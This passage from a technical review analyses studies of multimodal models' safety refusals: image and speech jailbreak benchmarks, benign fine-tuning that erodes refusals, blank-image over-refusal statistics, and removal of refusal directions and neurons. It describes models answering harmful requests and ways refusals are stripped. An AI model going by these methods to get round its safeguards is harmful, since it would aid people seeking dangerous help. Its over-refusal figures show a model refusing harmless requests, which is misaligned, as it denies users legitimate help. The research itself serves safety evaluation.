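Here $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the derived model after further training on VLGuard, and $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ is the same derived model after extra training on conversations about images. The merged model was as safe as $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ and lost only about 3 points of image accuracy relative to the original derived model. Averaging the two models requires no further training.

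The table slightly overstates the benefits of merging. The team chose the 0.4 ratio by trying several on the same benchmarks they report, which tends to inflate the results. They also don't report how often the merged LLaMA-2 model refuses harmless requests, although that was the main fault of its safe parent. The merged Vicuna model refused 31.1% of harmless requests, far fewer than the 92.8% its safe parent refused. But its image accuracy was 49.4%, almost 12 points below that of the Vicuna model with no safety training.

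### Forgetting or a habit of complying

Pantazopoulos and colleagues suspected that visual training makes a language model forget how to handle harmful requests. Wang and colleagues argue instead that the model can still recognize harmful requests, but that training on thousands of image questions with eager answers has given it a compliance bias, a tendency to go along with any request that comes with a picture. If the model has forgotten, a builder needs to train it on harmful examples again, whereas a model with a compliance bias may only need a reminder that it can refuse.

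Researchers took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images and replaced one answer in each conversation with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary examples and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the combined data with LoRA. Although the data taught the model nothing about harm, attack success fell from 96.4% to 5.6% on MM-SafetyBench and from 100% to 0.2% on FigStep. The model still answered 90.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 92.0% before this training.

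They argue from these numbers that the model could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusals made up 2,000 of the 7,000 examples, or 29%, so a model that couldn't tell the difference should refuse about 29% of everything. This model refused almost all of the attacks and few of the ordinary questions.

I would call that suggestive if the attacks looked like ordinary questions, but they don't.

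A FigStep image shows a harmful request as printed text above an empty numbered list, which the model has to fill in. Few questions in the ordinary training data look like this, so the model may have learned to refuse strange-looking prompts. Equally strange but harmless prompts, such as an empty list for baking a cake, would have tested that. The model did start refusing some harmless questions. On MMInstruct, another image dataset, the share of questions it answered fell from 100% to 88.4%, probably because many of them ask for descriptions, as the medical questions do.

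The compliance account also explains the image results better than the text results. After this training, the model refused 82.0% of the harmful typed questions in XSTest, up from 75.5%, while VLGuard raised the figure to 96.5%. Wang and colleagues did not test Vicuna, the backbone, on those questions, so they can't say how much adaptation had reduced refusals. When they instead added fake refusals to the full instruction tuning, as 2% or 5% of the data, attack success stayed near 60% on MM-SafetyBench and above 99% on FigStep.

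*MMAligner* (2026) later reported a consistent result. When four open models failed to refuse a harmful image request, between 83% and 98% of their answers engaged with what the user wanted. The models clearly understood the requests, but they may not have recognized them as harmful, since a model can understand a request without recognizing that it should refuse.

Newer models seem to fail less often than Lee's. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), attack success for Gemma 3, InternVL3.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL ranged from 17% to 47% on requests whose harmful part was in the image. Lee and colleagues used different requests, so the gap between these rates and their 96.2% doesn't measure progress. *MMAligner* compares text requests with image requests, and *Lingua-SafetyBench* compares finished models with one another. Neither gives a before-and-after figure, and it remains unclear how much of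 its refusal behavior a 2025 or 2026 backbone loses when a builder adds vision.

### Fine-tuning audio models on harmless speech

Lee and colleagues didn't fine-tune LLaMA-2 on a similar amount of harmless text as a control. Other researchers had already found that such fine-tuning can by itself weaken a text model's refusals, so the images may have had little to do with the weakened refusals.

Roh and colleagues included such a control in an April 2026 experiment that started from three finished audio models (Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio 7B). They trained the models further on harmless spoken questions, as a company might do to customize a model. They kept the encoder frozen and used LoRA to change the language model. The main training set, SD-QA, has 6,083 recordings of factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed. They tested the models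 on synthesized speech of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 939 from SafetyBench.

With randomly chosen recordings, attack success changed as follows.

| Model | Test set | Before | 25% of recordings | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | AdvBench | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | SafetyBench | 14.2% | 12.8% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | AdvBench | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
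| Audio Flamingo 3 | SafetyBench | 11.7% | 19.6% | 21.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AdvBench | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | SafetyBench | 3.4% | 19.3% | 22.4% | 21.9% |

Attack success rose in 15 of the 18 cases and fell slightly in the other three, all of which involved Kimi-Audio. These figures matter most to ordinary builders, who don't choose recordings with safety in mind.

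Roh and colleagues then chose harmless recordings that an automatic similarity measure rated as close to harmful requests, although the questions look innocent to a human reader. In the worst case, training on these recordings raised Kimi-Audio's attack success rate on AdvBench from 4.62% to 87.12%.

Training can evidently destroy this model's refusals, but the results vary so much with small changes that the 87% figure doesn't indicate what usually happens. The model that reached 87% scored 26.3% on SafetyBench, up from 14.2%. With twice as many recordings, chosen in the same way, attack success on AdvBench was 27.5%. With café noise added to the training recordings, attack success stayed at 1.0%.

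The results also depend on the training data. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate on AdvBench stayed below 2% after training on recordings selected from two other sets of questions. When the training answers included written reasoning, Audio Flamingo 3's rate rose by less than one point on AdvBench and fell on SafetyBench. Training on the recordings least similar to harmful requests kept Audio Flamingo 3 below its starting rate in every test, but Qwen2.5-Omni still got worse in most of them.

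As a control, the team trained two of the models on transcripts of the selected questions instead of the recordings. They left out Kimi-Audio because its training software requires audio. With a quarter of the data, Audio Flamingo 3's attack success rate on AdvBench fell to 2.1% after training on text and rose to 20.2% after training on speech. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was higher after training on text (16.4%) than on speech (9.4%). The form of the training data therefore affects attack success, but neither form was safer for both models.

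Roh and colleagues attribute this to how each model handles sound. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's projector moves speech into a region far from ordinary text, while Qwen2.5-Omni keeps the two close together, so training on text disturbs Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals more. This is plausible, and it helps that both models use Qwen2.5-7B as their backbone. But they also trained Qwen2.5-Omni with a learning rate five times as high as Audio Flamingo 3's, and Kimi-Audio with one ten times as high and for more passes over the data. With three models, each trained with different settings, the projector's design is only one possible cause.

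### Recognized but no longer refused

Roh and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting the original model's average activations on requests it answered from its average on requests it refused. They then measured how strongly each fine-tuned model's activations pointed in that direction. In layer 26 of Audio Flamingo 3, the average strength fell from about 186 to 34 after training on a quarter of the selected recordings, and to 8 after training on three quarters. Training on transcripts barely changed it with the smaller amount of data, consistent with the low success rate of attacks on that model.

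The measurement is less reliable for Qwen2.5-Omni. The original model answered only one of the 520 requests, so half of the calculation rests on a single example. The team also says that training on text suppressed the refusal signal more than training on speech did, but its values for a quarter of the data are about 42 for text and 37 for speech, which is the opposite pattern.

From this they conclude that the models still recognize harmful content and have only stopped refusing it, partly because the frozen encoder's output is unchanged. That output is indeed unchanged, but the encoder only supplies the sound. The language model is presumably what judges whether a request is harmful, and LoRA had changed it.

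A better argument comes from adding a short system prompt, which tells the model to refuse harmful requests, to one badly affected version of each model. Attack success on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to zero for Kimi-Audio, from 24.4% to zero for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.1% to 0.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni. A sentence in the prompt can't teach a model which requests are harmful, so these models must have kept some ability to recognize them. However, a model that refused everything would also score zero, and the results with the prompt cover only harmful requests.

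### How far the results apply

These teams trained the models themselves and could hold nearly everything else fixed, so their experiments are the best evidence that ordinary, harmless training can cause models to refuse less often. The experiments are weaker evidence about the size of the drop in a commercial product, because nearly all the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and the largest has 13 billion.

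Most of the figures come from automatic judges and depend on which judge was used. Wang and colleagues counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack. They had first tried a version of Llama Guard on the same image requests and got lower attack success rates, because it didn't classify some of the topics as harmful. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard and still got 96.4% on MM-SafetyBench, the same as Wang's figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The match is odd, and someone should read a few hundred of those answers before relying on the number.

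The training recipe is probably the biggest difference. LLaVA's instruction data has no category of refusals, whereas Meta and Microsoft say they included safety examples when they added vision to their models. Lee's model with safety data mixed in is closer to that practice. A commercial builder could also include typed requests, though how many do is unknown. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), which proposes a repair that needs no retraining, says multimodal models typically get little safety training of their own. If so, the public recipes may be more representative than they seem.

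Anyone who has just retrained a backbone still has the original on disk, and can measure how refusal changed by putting the same requests to both models. The test is quick compared with the training. Lee and colleagues spent about six hours on four H100 processors adapting a 7-billion-parameter model, and about a minute running the safety tests.

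## Tests that put the same request as text, image and speech

Measuring what adaptation changed requires both the backbone and the finished model. A tester who has only the finished model can still type a harmful request, put it in a picture, read it aloud, and compare the answers. In tests from 2026, many released vision-language models refused most harmful requests with or without an image, whereas the model that Lee and colleagues built in 2024 answered nearly all of those that came with images. The difference doesn't show that newer models inherit more from their backbones, because their builders may have added safety training on images or speech without saying so.

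### Ten vision-language models

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 472 harmful requests. They combined each of three kinds of typed prompt with each of eight image conditions. The prompt was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture of a harmful scene, and the harmful request written out as an image in each of three styles. GPT-4o labeled each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The table gives the refusal rate for five combinations.

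| Model | Harmful question, no image | Harmful question, blank image | Harmful question, harmful scene | Neutral question, harmful scene | Neutral question, written request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
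| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 90.9% | 87.4% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

When the typed question is harmful, adding an image hardly changes how often most of these models refuse. Five of them refuse more than 90% of the time in all eight conditions, and adding a harmful scene lowers the average refusal rate across the ten models only from 92.6% to 90.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the main exception. Its refusal rate falls by almost 14 points with a harmful scene but doesn't fall with an ordinary photograph. In about half the cases where it switches to answering, it mentions the image first. Qwen3-VL-2B refuses more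 often with any image than with none.

The rates are high partly because the team started with 992 requests and kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. Readers can therefore learn little from the study about how often these models refuse harmful requests in general, or about requests that a model refuses only half the time, where an image might change the outcome.

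Because the question is neutral, the harmful content is only in the image. InternVL3.5-8B refuses 57.8% of the time when the image shows a harmful scene and 89.2% when it shows the request in writing. All ten models refuse the written version more often. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends more on how much harmful text a model can read in the image than on what the image depicts.

That may be right, but a scene and a sentence don't carry the same information. Suppose the request is about laundering money and the picture shows a man counting banknotes at a desk. A model that lists the steps for counting banknotes has misread the picture, which is a different fault from recognizing money laundering and helping with it. The study didn't check how the models interpreted each scene. GPT-4o also had to label every answer as either a refusal or compliance, and an innocent answer about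 banknotes fits neither label. Some of the 31-point gap for InternVL3.5-8B probably comes from pictures it didn't recognize as harmful requests.

The unrelated harmless questions measure over-refusal. Without an image, no model refused more than 6.1% of them. With a harmful scene, refusal rates ranged from 3.5% to 41.6%. For some models, it made little difference whether the image was harmful. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.6% of the questions with a harmful scene and 18.4% with an ordinary photograph. The content did affect Qwen3-VL-32B's refusal rate, which was 24.8% with a harmful scene and 8.8% with an ordinary photograph.

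### Silencing neurons

Li and colleagues also looked inside the models for individual neurons that cause refusals. A neuron here is a single number that one layer computes. The team first picked candidates whose values differ between harmful requests the model refuses and harmless ones it answers. They then replaced each candidate's value with its average over a set $D$ of harmless requests,

$$\hat{a}_n = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} a_n(x)$$

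and measured how much less likely the model became to open with a refusal. A candidate counted only if its effect clearly exceeded that of 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when one goes silent, the team switched off the confirmed ones and searched again, for three rounds in all. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

With typed harmful requests, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. Silencing them lowered refusals of the harmful question by 43 points on average across the eight image conditions, and refusals of the neutral question with a harmful scene by 20 points. So these models' refusals of pictures depend at least partly on the same neurons as their refusals of text.

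A second search, using harmful pictures and the neutral question, found between zero and nine neurons per model. These neurons seem to respond to quirks of the images used in the search. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, silencing the only neuron found cut refusals by 40 points on held-out images from the same collections but didn't reduce them on images from other sources.

The effect on text requests varies a lot between models. Silencing the neurons lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on harmful questions by 72 points, but Qwen3.5-9B's by only 8. In Qwen3.5-9B, the neurons mostly control how refusals are worded. On one set of typed requests, silencing them removed stock refusal phrases about eleven times as often as it removed actual refusals.

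The team's further claim, that text refusal occupies about five directions in a model's activations while visual refusal needs at least 50, has weaker support. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing a single visual direction cut refusals by 30 points, while removing 100 text directions cut them by 7. The text effect stops growing after five directions, but it is so small that the method may simply have missed most of what drives text refusal in this model. (It did much better in GLM-4.1V, where five text directions removed 48 points.)

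We would expect a shared set of neurons if image refusals came from the backbone, but also if the builder trained the model on harmful images and that training used mechanisms the model already had. Li and colleagues didn't run the backbones, so they can't say whether the same neurons did the same job before anyone attached an encoder. This would be fairly easy to test on a model whose builder kept the backbone's architecture, since each neuron has a counterpart at the same position in the original.

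### What a blank image does

In September 2026, Zhang, Feng and colleagues reported an odd form of over-refusal in *The Uncontrolled Variable*. They sent harmless requests to several models twice, once as text alone and once with a plain white image attached. The image contained no information about the request, but it changed the answers to borderline questions (harmless ones that sound risky). They also sent 100 harmful requests to most of the models.

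| Model | Access | Borderline harmless requests refused, text → blank image | Attack success, text → blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | hosted | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | hosted | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | hosted | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | hosted | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | open-weight | 51% → 83% | 2% → 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | open-weight | 4% → 13% | – |
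| InternVL3-8B | open-weight | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open-weight | 37% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| Pixtral 12B | open-weight | 4% → 3% | 48% → 81% |

On three of the four hosted models, the blank image raised refusals of borderline requests by 23 to 51 percentage points. Among the open models, the effect was large only in Qwen3-VL-8B. Refusals of completely neutral instructions mostly didn't change, except on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where they rose from 1% to 14%. This fits Li's results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in which a blank image raised refusals of ordinary harmless questions only from 2.0% to 5.3%. A tester who uses only plainly harmless or plainly harmful questions would miss the effect.

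Zhang and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations.

They sent the same image file and exactly the same text with every request, and ran both versions in the same session because hosted models can answer the same prompt differently from one day to the next. Their first 100 borderline questions covered only deception and harassment, so they repeated the test on three hosted models with 300 questions from ten topics and found a larger effect. A line drawing of a rabbit also raised refusals on the three affected hosted models, so the effect is not specific to blank images.

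Another possibility is that the model refuses more often when its input is longer. Qwen3-VL-8B converts a large blank image into 2,304 tokens, so the team padded the text with about as many tokens of irrelevant sentences. The model refused 54% of the time with or without the padding, and 86% with the image.

A hosting company might also run its own filter on requests with images. Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma 3 12B on their own server and through Amazon's service, and the refusal rates differed by at most 3 points. Gemma shows only a small effect, so this isn't strong evidence about the other hosted models. The result for Qwen3-VL-8B is better evidence because the team ran it themselves with no filter. They picked it from a scan of five models because its effect was large, but they measured it three times and got increases of 28 to 32 points.

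Telling the model to disregard the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in refusals on the three affected hosted models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is unaffected by a blank image, a similar instruction raised refusals from 14% to 40%. It said that any attached file was a placeholder, although nothing was attached.

Someone who builds on a model like Qwen3-VL-8B gets this behavior along with the parameters. Adding vision doesn't seem to cause it by itself, since the effect is absent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and small in the older Qwen2-VL-7B (72% to 80%). Zhang and colleagues point out that the safety training, encoder and pretraining data change together in a new release, so comparing releases can't identify the cause.

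### Failing to refuse and failing to understand

Suppose a tester reads 100 harmful requests aloud to a model and gets 20 harmful answers, an attack success rate of 20%. If the model understood only 60 of the requests, and all 20 harmful answers came from those, the rate among understood requests is 33%. If the next version recognizes speech better but is otherwise unchanged, its measured attack success rate will rise, and it will look as though the builder had made it less likely to refuse.

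Some researchers therefore count only the requests a model understood:

$$\text{conditional attack success} = \frac{\text{understood requests with a harmful answer}}{\text{understood requests}}$$

Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* to compare Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio with Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. They had a single synthetic voice read 1,400 unsafe prompts in 14 categories and used a language model to judge the answers. Phi-4 refused 50.0% of the spoken prompts it understood, answered 39.6% harmlessly, and gave harmful answers to 9.9%. The corresponding figures for Qwen2-Audio were 46.2%, 41.9% and 11.4%.

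Refusal rate alone is a poor measure here because many responses are neither refusals nor harmful. On controversial topics, Phi-4 refused only 10% of the prompts and gave harmful answers to only 1%, its lowest rates in any category. Many of these prompts are provocative remarks that a model can answer harmlessly, so refusing isn't always the best response.

Aloufi and colleagues also gave both models the prompts as text. They report that safety was about 31% worse with speech than with text for Qwen2-Audio and 22% worse for Phi-4. The Phi-4 figure is evidence about whether the backbone's safety carries over to speech, because that model's frozen backbone handles typed requests by itself. If the figure is right, Phi-4 handles spoken requests less safely than its backbone handles typed ones, even though its speech training included safety examples.

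That figure is hard to rely on, though, because the paper gives no formula for it and the reference to the table behind it is broken. The judge's safety labels also matched a human annotator's in only 68% of 50 cases, so the small differences between the two models mean very little.

The comprehension check also has a weakness. The judge decided whether a model had understood a prompt by reading its answer, but a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" fits almost any harmful request, and a model could give it after recognizing a single alarming word.

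Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested understanding separately in *Omni-SafetyBench*. For each harmful input, they also asked the model a harmless question about what it could see or hear, and five language models voted on whether the description was right. This is a better check, although a model too cautious to describe the input would fail it, and its refusals wouldn't count.

The benchmark, which first appeared in 2025, puts each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms. Some forms use one kind of input, some combine text with an image, a video or audio, and some combine text and audio with an image or video. The 2026 version covers 11 models, and the table gives conditional attack success for five of them.

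| Model | One kind of input | Text with image, video or audio | Text and audio with image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |

All 11 models gave harmful answers more often when given sound and pictures together than when given one kind of input. Failure to perceive the inputs can't explain this, since the rates cover only inputs the models could describe. The first column averages text with images, video and audio, so the increase doesn't measure how much less safe a model is than when it handles text alone.

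Pan and colleagues also combine the rates into summary scores, which are less useful than the rates themselves. Their consistency score is $e^{-5\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a model's safety across the 24 forms. Unified-IO 2 scores highest, at 0.83, because it gives harmful answers about 60% of the time whatever the input. Some of the safety scores also look wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro on the most complex inputs, the highest score possible under the paper's formula and rates is about 0.69, but the table lists 0.75.

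### Harmless speech that sounds harmful

Background sound can also make an alarming spoken request harmless by giving it context. A question about how to destroy an opponent, for example, is less worrying when a video game is playing in the background. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases by mixing 500 harmful-sounding spoken requests with sounds that give them a harmless context, from settings such as farms, kitchens, emergencies and sports events. Varying the voices brings the total to 3,000 recordings. In a sample, human annotators judged 92% of the requests harmful without the background sound and 95% of the mixtures harmless.

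The 12 models they tested refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the mixtures. They also heard the requests without the background, where refusing is correct. Yang and colleagues combine the two results into one score,

$$M = \frac{2 \, T (1 - O)}{T + (1 - O)}$$

where $T$ is the share of harmful speech a model refuses and $O$ is the share of harmless mixtures it refuses. Solving for $T$ gives the last column below.

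| Model | Harmless mixtures refused | Score $M$ | Harmful speech refused (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8% | 82.8 | 83% |
| MiMo-Audio | 18.0% | 54.8 | 41% |
| GPT-Audio Mini | 20.2% | 39.2 | 26% |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.0% | 78.9 | 90% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 48.8% | 58.7 | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.2% | 48.0 | 83% |

Qwen2-Audio and MiMo-Audio have similarly low over-refusal rates, but MiMo-Audio's is low because it refuses few requests of any kind. GPT-Audio Mini refuses 26% of requests without a background and 20% of the same requests with one, a difference of only 6 percentage points.

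Qwen2-Audio has the best score, which is a little surprising because it is the older of the two Qwen models in the table. It may be good at using the background sound to interpret what the speaker means, or it may be bad at recognizing speech over noise and refuse less because it missed the alarming words. Human listeners found the speech in the mixtures clear, but the team didn't check which words each model recognized.

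Yang and colleagues have good evidence that the models give too little weight to background sounds. When they added a written description of the sounds, each of the 12 models over-refused less on average. Some of the remaining refusals may also be misunderstandings, because the judge counted statements like "I don't have access" as refusals. They didn't test the requests as text, so their results don't show how much of the over-refusal came from the backbones.

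### Why a good score doesn't show inheritance

Two models could both score 95% in a test like Li's even if only one kept its backbone's original refusals. One builder might adapt the backbone so gently that its refusals survive and also work on images. Another might destroy the refusals with ordinary image training, then restore them with a few thousand examples of harmful pictures paired with polite refusals. Lee's experiment with VLGuard showed that this repair doesn't need much data.

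Meta and Microsoft disclosed their safety examples, but other developers may have added some without saying so. A good score on image, speech or even typed requests may therefore reflect refusals the builder added rather than ones carried over from the language model.

A bad score is more informative than a good one. If a model refuses a request as text but understands and answers the same request as an image, its text refusal didn't carry over to that image, whatever training it had.

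The same problem affects any comparison with the steep losses in the 2024 experiments, and some of the contrast comes from the tests themselves. Li and colleagues selected requests that models refuse as text, while most of Lee's typed requests were attempts to trick the model. Li's main condition also puts the harm in the typed question, while the 2024 image tests often put it in the picture. The closest match is Li's condition that pairs a neutral question with a harmful request written in the image. It resembles the FigStep test, which LLaVA-1.5 failed every time in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Li's ten models refused between 62% and 100% of the requests in that condition. Differences in judging and wording can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

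Some models still do badly on the newer tests, so the tests aren't simply easier. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a blank image raised the attack success rate by 39 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 33 points for Pixtral 12B, a 2024 model from Mistral AI. The rate for Qwen3-VL-8B stayed at 1 to 2%.

The newer models refuse more, but the 2024 results may still hold for adaptation without added safety data. The improvement might come from safety training on images, from backbones whose refusals are harder to disturb, or from better joint training, and tests of finished models can't separate these causes. The models' developers have everything they need to do so by training a current backbone twice with a current recipe, once with the safety examples and once without.

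## Where refusal sits inside derived models

Some researchers have studied a model's activations, the vectors each layer passes to the next, to learn where its refusals come from. In the audio models they examined, refusal depends mainly on the language model's middle and later layers, and hardly at all on any single direction in the projector's output. Work on images and combined inputs suggests that a model can keep the ability to refuse and still not refuse a request presented in a new form.

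### Computing a refusal direction

The refusal direction that Roh and colleagues measured comes from research on text models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each one a single direction on which refusal depended. To compute such a direction, a researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, records the activation $h$ at one layer and one position, and subtracts the averages:

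$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

For a new request, the reading $h \cdot r$ gives its position along this direction. Removing the direction means subtracting that component and keeping everything else:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\, r$$

A real activation has thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose activations average (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto $r$ is 6.4 for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless one, so the midpoint is 3.9. A new request with activation (2, 6) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.0, which is above the midpoint, so it looks harmful. Removing the component along $r$ leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose projection is zero.

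Whether removing the direction changes the model's answer depends on the later layers. Suppose models A and B both have a reading of 6.0 along the direction and a refusal score of 2.1, where a positive score means the model refuses. In model A, the later layers compute the score as the reading minus 3.9, so removing the direction lowers the score to −3.9 and the model stops refusing. In model B, the later layers compute the score from other positions in the prompt, so removal leaves it at 2.1 and the model still refuses. A classifier trained on the reading would do equally well in both models, so its accuracy shows only that the information is present. Removing the direction tests whether the model's behavior depends on that information.

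Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them to the activations still had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined 30 to 50% of the vague or impossible requests.

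A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that text models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions, and that pushing activations along the two directions had opposite effects in a task designed to tell them apart. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.16, according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026).

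### Removing the direction from audio models

In September 2026, Foo and Lee used removal to test whether refusals of harmful spoken requests depend on the audio parts of a model or on its language model. They took 588 harmful requests from standard test sets and paired each with a harmless one on the same subject, such as a request for malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. A synthetic voice read both aloud. In the main test, they held back four of the 14 harm categories so that they never tested a direction on the categories they had used to compute it.

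They measured the model's lean toward refusal at the first output token. They listed words that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and words that open an answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". If $R$ and $C$ are the two lists and $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$, the lean is

$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t} = \log \frac{P(R)}{P(C)}$$

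For harmful speech, Qwen2.5-Omni's average $G$ was 6.85, which makes a refusal opener about 940 times as likely as an answer opener.

| Where Foo and Lee removed the direction in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in $G$ |
|---|---|
| projector | −0.013 |
| layer 8 | −0.10 |
| layer 14 | −2.51 |
| layer 16 | −7.10 |
| layer 17 | −9.19 |
| layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 of the model's 28 cut the ratio of refusal openers to answer openers by a factor of about 1,200, while removing it at the projector changed the ratio by about 1%. Removing random directions changed $G$ by at most 0.02 anywhere, so the effect at layer 16 doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

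Layer 8 behaves like model B in the example. The reading there separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction has little effect. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered $G$ by 6.01. Later layers may compensate when the direction is removed from only one early layer, but this result doesn't establish that, because the group includes layer 15, which has a large effect by itself.

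The tiny effect at the projector is easy to overinterpret. When Foo and Lee replaced the audio encoder's output with zeros, $G$ fell by 4.7 in a small test of 16 recordings, so the model does rely on the audio. The comparison between the projector and the language model is also uneven. Foo and Lee computed the projector's direction by averaging over all the slices of sound in a recording, but in the language model they used the last position in the prompt, where the model has already processed the whole sentence. Harmfulness usually depends on how the words in a sentence combine, so a single direction in the slices was unlikely to capture much of it. Removing 16 directions at the projector changed $G$ by only 0.14, but a signal that is more spread out, or that varies from position to position, could remain after that removal.

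### Text and speech share a direction

Foo and Lee also computed a direction from the same requests as typed text, skipping the audio parts. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 0.99 of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. On typed requests, removing the speech direction had 0.73 of the effect of removing the text direction. To check whether identical wording explained the transfer, they paraphrased some of the spoken requests, and the effect on these was still 0.75 of the original.

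This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals of typed and spoken requests depend on much the same direction, but weaker evidence that the model inherited that direction from Qwen2.5. The typed requests apparently went through the language model inside Qwen2.5-Omni, which Alibaba had already retrained, and not through the original Qwen2.5. Retraining could have created or reshaped the shared direction. A direct test of inheritance would require computing the direction in the original Qwen2.5 and removing it from Qwen2.5-Omni.

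DeSTA2.5 comes closer to such a test because its language model is frozen, so whatever is disrupted by removing the direction in those layers comes from Llama 3.1. Removing the direction at layer 20 lowered $G$ by 6.03, compared with 0.07 at the audio interface. However, DeSTA2.5 also receives an automatic transcript of the speech, so it may be refusing the transcript just as Llama 3.1 refuses a typed request.

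### How much removal changes

The 7.10 drop in $G$ depends heavily on the choice of harmless requests. Foo and Lee generated theirs from templates, while the harmful requests were ordinary commands, so the direction partly captures the difference in sentence form. When they recomputed the direction using natural harmless questions from XSTest, removing it at layer 16 lowered $G$ by only 1.79, which divides the ratio of openers by about six instead of 1,200. Removing it at layer 8 changed $G$ by only 0.03, so the middle of the language model still matters far more. Foo and Lee therefore describe the direction as linked to refusal and don't claim that it represents harmfulness alone.

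A change in the first token also often leaves the answer unchanged.

| Model | Backbone | Harmful requests refused | Average $G$ | Change in $G$ after removal | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5 | 1.00 | 6.85 | −7.10 | 0.75 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 0.24 |
| Voxtral Mini | Ministral | 0.60 | 4.08 | −5.56 | 0.49 |
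| Ultravox v0.4.1 | Llama 3.1 | 0.83 | 13.12 | −7.69 | 0.10 |
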